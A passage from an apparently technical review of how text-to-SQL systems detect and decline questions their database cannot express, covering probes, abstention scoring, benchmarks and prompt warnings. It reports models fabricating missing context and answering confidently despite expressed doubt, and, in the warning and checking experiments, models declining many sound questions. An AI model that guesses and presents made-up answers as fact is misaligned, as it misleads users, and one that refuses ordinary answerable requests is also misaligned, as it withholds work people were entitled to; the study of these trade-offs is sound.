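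At most a small part of these results concerns ontology gaps. AMBROSIA, one of the four sets, tests ambiguous questions, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension without a database. MD-Enterprise is a private Chinese collection about finance, staff and retail. The researchers' instructions for judging answerability list nine kinds of unanswerable question, most of them requests for predictions, opinions, advice or explanations. One example asks how capable an employee is at work. The probe scored about 99% on this set, but DeepSeek's chat model scored 97.2% with only a prompt, so these questions seem easy to recognise.

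*Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduces TriageSQL, a dataset assembled from some 20 earlier ones. Its four unanswerable classes are small talk and other improper input, ambiguous questions, questions beyond ordinary SQL, and questions that need information from outside the database. Most examples in the last class were made by deleting one to three columns that the correct query needs. For example, the question "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?" comes with a table whose "nation" column has been deleted.

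TriageSQL's test set has 2,500 questions, 500 in each class. Ren and colleagues tested their probe on 300 questions per dataset. If their version of TriageSQL kept the original proportions among the unanswerable classes, about 37 of its 300 questions had missing columns, or 3% of the 1,200 questions behind the average. They report no separate score for the missing-column questions, and a probe could misclassify all of them and still do well overall.

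TriageSQL also shows that a detector can find deleted columns without comparing the question with the schema, because a table with a column removed may look incomplete. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues added answerable questions whose tables were also missing columns, but only ones the query didn't need. On a development set with these controls, a small language model, RoBERTa, detected the missing-information class with an F1 of 0.49. When they left the controls out of both training and testing, F1 rose to 0.74, because much of the model's apparent skill at finding gaps came from noticing damaged tables.

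Word choice can mislead in a similar way. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared signals from five models on SelfAware, a collection that mixes factual questions with ones that have no settled answer. The signals were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random question from one class above a random question from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99 and output confidence only 0.54 to 0.67, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. On real forum questions with false presuppositions, where the two classes have similar wording, hidden states scored only 0.69 to 0.73 and output confidence was close to chance.

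Wagner's results seem to contradict those of Bacciu and colleagues, who found confidence useful but activations alone not useful. However, the tasks differ, and Wagner used the full hidden state at the end of the prompt, while Bacciu and colleagues reduced the activations to variances. The comparison class also matters, because Wagner found that confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones but hardly separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. In the gap test of Bacciu and colleagues, every query in the non-gap class was correct, so confidence could help without specifically indicating gaps.

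Ren and colleagues mention that their probe sometimes failed when the schema had a column with a similar but wrong meaning, such as "revenue" where the question needed gross profit. These gaps are the most important to detect, because a query that substitutes the similar column returns a believable but wrong figure.

### From one database to another

Ren and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset and list transfer to other datasets as a limitation. Training takes about 300 examples and ten minutes on one graphics processor, so they consider it practical to train a new probe for each setting. This takes little computation, but someone has to supply questions that the new database is known to be unable to express. The database's owner could make some by hiding columns, as Zhang and colleagues did, if the training set also includes the kind of control they used.

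Nobody seems to have trained a probe on gaps in one schema and tested it on gaps in a very different one. The nearest evidence comes from reading comprehension, where a passage lacks the answer, rather than a schema lacking a relation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on Google's Gemma 2 to detect when the answer was missing. The probes were 85 to 90% accurate on passages like those in their training data, but accuracy on other kinds of question varied widely.

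Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, got better results from an even simpler method. They average a model's hidden states over unanswerable questions, do the same for answerable ones, and subtract:

v = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable).

The method computes a direction in the space of hidden states at each of many layers and positions, and keeps the one that, when added to the hidden states, most increases the model's probability of replying "unanswerable". To score a new question, it scales this direction to length 1 and takes the dot product with the question's hidden state. A high score means the state resembles those of unanswerable questions.

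On the dataset used to derive its direction, this method caught 82 to 84% of the unanswerable questions on average, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On other datasets, its recall fell by 7.4% on average and the classifier's by 30.2%. The direction still worked well on those datasets, but the best threshold differed between them. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold with labelled questions from the new dataset, performance was only 2.6% below that of a direction derived from that dataset. They had 800 labelled questions per dataset for resetting it.

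They also showed that the direction influences what the models do. When they added it strongly to the hidden states, the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions but also 95.2% of the answerable ones. This makes the direction unsuitable as a permanent adjustment, though it is still useful for deciding when to refuse.

How well a probe transfers between datasets seems to depend on why the questions are unanswerable. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six recent open models. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.90 for transfer between two sets of passages without the answer, and 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems with a missing quantity. It ranged from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94 for transfer between mathematics and passages at one choice of layer. Some transfer from passages to schemas is plausible, because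 a schema without the needed column resembles a passage without the answer more than it resembles an incomplete mathematics problem. However, none of these datasets contains a schema.

Detectors for invented tool calls have a similar limit. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports accuracies of 72.7% to 86.4% for detectors that use a model's last layer, and leaves a single detector that works across model families to future work.

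Prompting a model to decline is often a strong alternative to using a probe. Kamiński and colleagues found that blocking answers with a probe worked better than leaving the model alone, but a one-line instruction to decline when unsure worked better still. *Query Carefully* (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the schema, explicit rules for when not to answer, and examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model detected missing columns nearly perfectly, though the whole test had only 80 questions in eight categories. Lin and colleagues likewise found that, with a warning, current models recognised most requests for something the schema plainly lacked, but the warning was much less effective when the researchers had withheld part of the schema. Prompts also work with commercial models such as GPT and Claude, whose hidden states customers cannot access.

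## Declining to answer and the effect on reliability

A system that declines to answer when it detects a possible gap gives fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be right. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and reliability is the share of those answers that are right. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. A parser that answers only the question it has the highest confidence in may be 100% reliable, but its coverage is very low. Answering every question gives full coverage, but includes the questions the parser is most likely to get wrong.

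### A thousand questions, a hundred with gaps

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 100 of which have an ontology gap. The parser cannot decline to answer, but users get no answer if its query fails to run. At the rates from the withheld-symbol experiment by Bacciu and colleagues, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Questions | Queries that run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 900 | 834 | 743 | 91 |
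| Questions with a gap | 100 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 743 | 137 |

Coverage is 88% and reliability is 84%. Without the gap questions, 11% of the delivered queries would be wrong, instead of about 16%. A tenth of the questions have gaps, but they cause a third of the wrong queries. If a third of the questions had gaps, as in GrailQAbility, about 29% of the delivered queries would be wrong.

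Constrained decoding would reduce reliability here because all 100 gap queries would run. Even if it also corrected all 66 failed ordinary queries, 191 of the 1,000 answers (19%) would come from wrong queries.

Users may see slightly fewer wrong answers than these figures imply, because an incorrect query can still return the right answer. The query about Columbus checked only whether he died before 2020, not what he died of. For someone who died in 2021, the same check would have correctly returned "no".

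### How sure the system has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c.

This is more than 0 when p(1 + c) > c, so the system should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c).

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores zero. The system should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure if c = 1, 75% sure if c = 3, and 91% sure if c = 10. If c = 0, it should always answer, even when its guess is poor.

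The same scoring shows whether a detector is worth using. Bacciu and colleagues' best detector caught about 46% of the gap queries that ran and rejected about 3% of the correct ones. In the example, it would block 21 wrong queries and 23 right ones, raising reliability from 84% to 86% but lowering coverage from 88% to 84%. This improves the score only if c is above about 1.1. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the calculation ignores some ordinary errors that the detector would also catch.

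The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is right, which can differ greatly from a parser's confidence. In the crime-rate example, masking raised the parser's probability for "population" from 0.15 to 0.75. A system that treated 0.75 as its chance of being right would answer for any c below 3, even though the answer is certain to be wrong.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set c to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. If two models have the same knowledge, but one declines to answer when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser ranks higher because it is sometimes right and never loses points for being wrong. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

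Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide such a response may score lower than a fair one that contains made-up facts. Text-to-SQL benchmarks that contain only answerable questions also give no credit for declining, so a parser that declines scores zero, the same as one that writes a wrong query.

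Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which inverts the rule above. For a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%). One model can be the best at every threshold if the instructions state it; otherwise, the best model depends on whether the penalty favours caution or boldness. The researchers want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because an extra test for made-up answers would have little influence alongside them.

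Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. For a parser, a question that needs a concept with no symbol is one of these. The 2025 paper argues that incentives lead models to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing they cause.

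### Charging for wrong queries

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier text-to-SQL benchmark with penalties. It combines questions about flights, university courses, hospital records and the Spider databases. Half of the test questions are infeasible, meaning that no SQL query over the database can answer them. About three fifths of these ask for a column that doesn't exist. The researchers invented the missing columns instead of deleting real ones, so the databases don't look damaged. Some of the invented columns resemble a real one in another table, some would fit naturally into the database, such as the duration of a song, and others are out of place, such as the product category of a battle.

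A right query earns 1 point, and so does declining an infeasible question. Declining a feasible question scores 0. A wrong query costs c, as does any query for an infeasible question. Because a correct refusal now earns a point, the threshold for answering is higher. Let q be the chance that the question is feasible, and suppose the parser never errs on feasible questions. Answering earns q − (1 − q)c on average and declining earns 1 − q, so the parser should answer only if

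q > (1 + c) / (2 + c).

With c = 10, even this perfect parser has to be 92% sure that the database can express the question.

The table shows results for three of the systems on the flight questions. GPT-3.5 writes the SQL in all of them, and GPT-4o does the screening and checking. Each wrong query lowers the score by c, so the shares of right and wrong queries can be calculated from the published scores at c = 0 and c = 10. All figures are percentages.

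| System | Feasible: right query | Feasible: wrong query | Feasible: declined | Infeasible: declined | Reliability | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens questions first | 79.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 98.8 | 81 | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| Answers only if five attempts agree | 34.5 | 3.0 | 62.5 | 97.9 | 87 | 66.2 | 41.0 |
| Screens questions, then checks queries | 9.0 | 0.6 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 93 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
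| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Screening caught nearly all the infeasible questions, so almost all of the first system's wrong queries were for questions the database could express. Checking the queries as well removed 96% of those errors, but also 89% of the correct queries. Reliability rose by 12 points, but the system then answered fewer than one feasible question in ten.

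Lee and colleagues report 56 scores at c = 10, for 14 systems on four datasets, and only two are higher than the score for declining every question. One is the 51.4 in the table. The other comes from a system that wrote a single correct query for the Spider questions and declined the rest. The researchers consider a system fit for use if its score is above 0, which seems too lenient when a system that never answers scores 50.

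The score of 50 depends on half of the questions being infeasible. If gaps made up 10% of the questions, as in the earlier example, a system that declined every question would score 10. The parser in that example would score higher than this as long as c stayed below about 5, counting its failed gap queries as refusals.

These models are old, and current ones write better SQL, but one error is still instructive because it passed both the screening and the check. The question was about the average "attendance capacity" of all shows in an orchestra database, which records attendance but not capacity. The system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

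### Warning the model

Current models can simply be told to look for problems. An October 2026 study by Lin and colleagues examined how this affects coverage and reliability. It used a plain request for SQL, a warning of possible errors, and a prompt stating that the question was flawed, which was false for half of the questions.

The first five rows of the table are averages over the 16 models. The fourth and fifth cover 1,726 of the 1,800 sound questions. The last two rows apply the averages to 1,000 questions, 10% of them flawed.

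| | Plain prompt | "May contain errors" | "Is flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recognised | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flawed questions declined (half credit for partial refusals) | 17.7% | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Sound questions given SQL | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Sound questions given correct SQL | 71.3% | 65.2% | 39.9% |
| Correct share of the SQL for sound questions | 72.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Coverage in the example | 97% | 85% | 48% |
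| Reliability in the example | 66% | 69% | 75% |

The warning more than doubled the share of flaws recognised, but reliability in the example rises by only 3 points because most of the wrong queries are for sound questions, where the warning didn't help. The models declined more of the sound questions, but the SQL they still wrote was correct exactly as often as before, so they were no more likely to decline the questions they would have got wrong. Of the roughly 150 refusals in the example, 88 are of sound questions.

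If declining scores 0, the warning improves the total score when c is above about 0.8. Telling the model that every question is flawed scores higher than the milder warning when c is above 1.6, but above 3 even that prompt's total is negative. The reliability figures are probably somewhat too low, because many of the questions come from *BIRD*, in which Jin and Zhu found many faulty reference queries.

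Models differ so much that the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. When told in the prompt that the question was flawed, Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for 0.4% of the questions that were actually sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote SQL for 94.1% of them and still recognised 92.3% of the flaws.

With the plain prompt, the models often recognised a flaw in the question but wrote SQL anyway. The other two prompts required a verdict on whether the question was valid, and the models nearly always acted on their verdict. They declined completely in 94% of cases where they called a flawed question invalid, and wrote SQL in 99.9% of cases where they called one valid. Asking for a verdict seems to be a simple way to stop a model from writing SQL for a question it has recognised as flawed.

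Even when warned, the models had difficulty with missing schema elements. Lin and colleagues published results by type of flaw only for the milder warning. With that warning, the models scored 56.8% on declining when part of the schema was withheld, and they identified the missing element as the problem in only 47.4% of cases. They identified the problem in 91.5% of cases when a question openly conflicted with the schema.

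Examples in the prompt can help too. The Llama model in *Query Carefully* detected about 35% of the 80 unanswerable questions when given only rules for when to decline, and nearly 80% when given examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The examples may have made the test easier, because the unanswerable ones came from the same set of 80 and were the most similar to the question being tested. The model detected only half of the questions about values missing from the data and 30% of those that could refer to more than one column.

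*Query Carefully* also gave the model up to three attempts to repair queries that failed to run. The repairs removed the database errors but increased the number of wrong results, so at least some questions that had ended in an error now ended in a wrong answer.

### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to decline a question when it lacks what it needs to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, unknown answers or missing context. It also compared two models with versions that had extra training in reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. They often made up the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt.

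Letting a model reason longer made its answers more accurate but generally made it abstain less. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. A carefully written system prompt helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse in the stage that rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Kalai and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this, because that stage gives no reward for a justified refusal. However, the result comes from one model, and none of the 20 datasets involves writing queries over a schema.

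In a follow-up study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small open reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked essential information or were otherwise impossible to solve. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but they did so for only 17% to 54% of them. Otherwise, they made up the missing details or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

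The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have run out of tokens, it declined at one of these points. Simple classifiers that used the models' hidden states could also tell solvable from unsolvable problems by the end of the reasoning, mostly with over 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used such a classifier to monitor the reasoning and steer the model towards declining. This raised correct refusals to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

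These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The progress of newer models on Lin and colleagues' text-to-SQL tests suggests that reasoning and abstention can improve together.

### Asking the user

A system that is unsure what the user means can ask before it answers or declines. Sullutrone and colleagues measured the benefit of asking with simulated users, each with a particular meaning in mind. On the ambiguous questions in their *BIRD*-based set, the models wrote the right query 20.3% of the time when they had to respond at once, 64.6% when they could ask, and 72.4% when they were given the meaning in advance. The prompt always stated the kind of ambiguity in the question. The first figure was bound to be low because each question had two users with different meanings, and one query can seldom satisfy both.

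Without help, the models mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for answerable ones. They asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations, compared with 80% when the prompt identified the ambiguity. The main problem was their failure to ask, since once they had asked a relevant question and got a reply, their queries were nearly as accurate (within 3 points) as when they knew the meaning from the start.

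Comparing one model's answers with another's would not reveal this kind of error. On questions where at least five models favoured one of the two meanings, 94% of them favoured the same one, although half of the simulated users meant the other.

A clarifying question can't supply a missing relation. Sullutrone and colleagues classify questions that need missing tables or columns as unanswerable, and the correct response in their test is an explanation. But a clarifying question can still help if the inventory has something close to what the user asked for. The system that averaged attendance could have told the user that the database records attendance but not capacity, and asked whether attendance would do. If the user agreed, the answer would be correct for the revised question. We don't know how often real users would accept such an offer, or accept it without thinking, because the simulated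 users in this study had fixed meanings in mind and always cooperated.

### Answering only approved questions

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes a stricter design, which sales staff at Apple used for about two years. It works as follows:

1. A language model picks out what the user has specified, such as a product, a city and a date.
2. An ordinary program looks for a matching question template. People who knew the data had written a few thousand of these, each with a fixed translation into SQL.
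3. If a template matches, the system restates the question in plain words and the user confirms it.
4. A program without a language model builds and runs the query.
5. If no template matches, the system asks for more details or shows the nearest questions that it can answer.

Wu calls this structural abstention. The system needs no confidence threshold, because it cannot represent a question that has no template. If someone asks for the crime rate of France and no template covers crime, the system has nothing to run. The language model might still misread the request as one for the population. The user would then see "What is the population of France?" before any number, so the error would be much easier to notice than one in SQL.

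The design has limits, most of which Wu acknowledges. Users may confirm a question without reading it carefully, and a badly written template gives the same wrong answer every time. Coverage is limited to the templates somebody has written. Wu recommends the design only where users take answers as fact, ask the same kinds of question repeatedly, and lose more from an error than from a refusal. The paper gives no figures for accuracy or coverage, so it shows that such a system can operate but not how well it works.

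Wu also suggests passing questions without a template to an ordinary parser. This would restore some coverage, but every question with a gap would go to the parser. Suppose the templates cover 600 of the 900 ordinary questions in the earlier example. The parser would get the other 300 and all 100 questions with gaps. At the same rates, about 24% of its delivered queries would be wrong, compared with 16% before. Answers from the parser would therefore need a clear label.

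### Adding the missing symbol

Declining protects the user from a wrong answer but leaves the question unanswered. The system's owner can also add relations to the inventory. If new relations covered half of the gap questions in the example, and the parser used them as well as it uses the old ones, coverage would rise from 88% to 90% and the share of delivered queries that are wrong would fall from 16% to 13%. Declining, by contrast, can reduce wrong queries only by lowering coverage.

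The assumption about the parser is optimistic, because a parser trained to decline may reject valid relations it hasn't seen before, as TIARA did. A language model that reads the schema in its prompt should adapt more easily if someone adds the new relation to that schema with a clear description. In Wu's design, each new concept needs its own templates.

Refusals can show a database's owner which symbols to add, but only if they name the missing concept. The owner can act on 40 logged refusals that name "crime rate", but not on 40 that read only "cannot answer". The named concepts still need checking, because models given a warning identified a withheld schema element in fewer than half of the cases. Some refusals will also concern concepts that the inventory can already express, for which the owner may only have to supply a formula.

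Adding a symbol for a missing concept helps answer a question only if the facts are also available. A new "crime rate" relation without figures only turns the ontology gap into missing data, and someone still has to collect the figures. Each new symbol can also be mistaken for a similar concept that another question needs. The wrong average for "attendance capacity" was possible only because the table had an attendance column.
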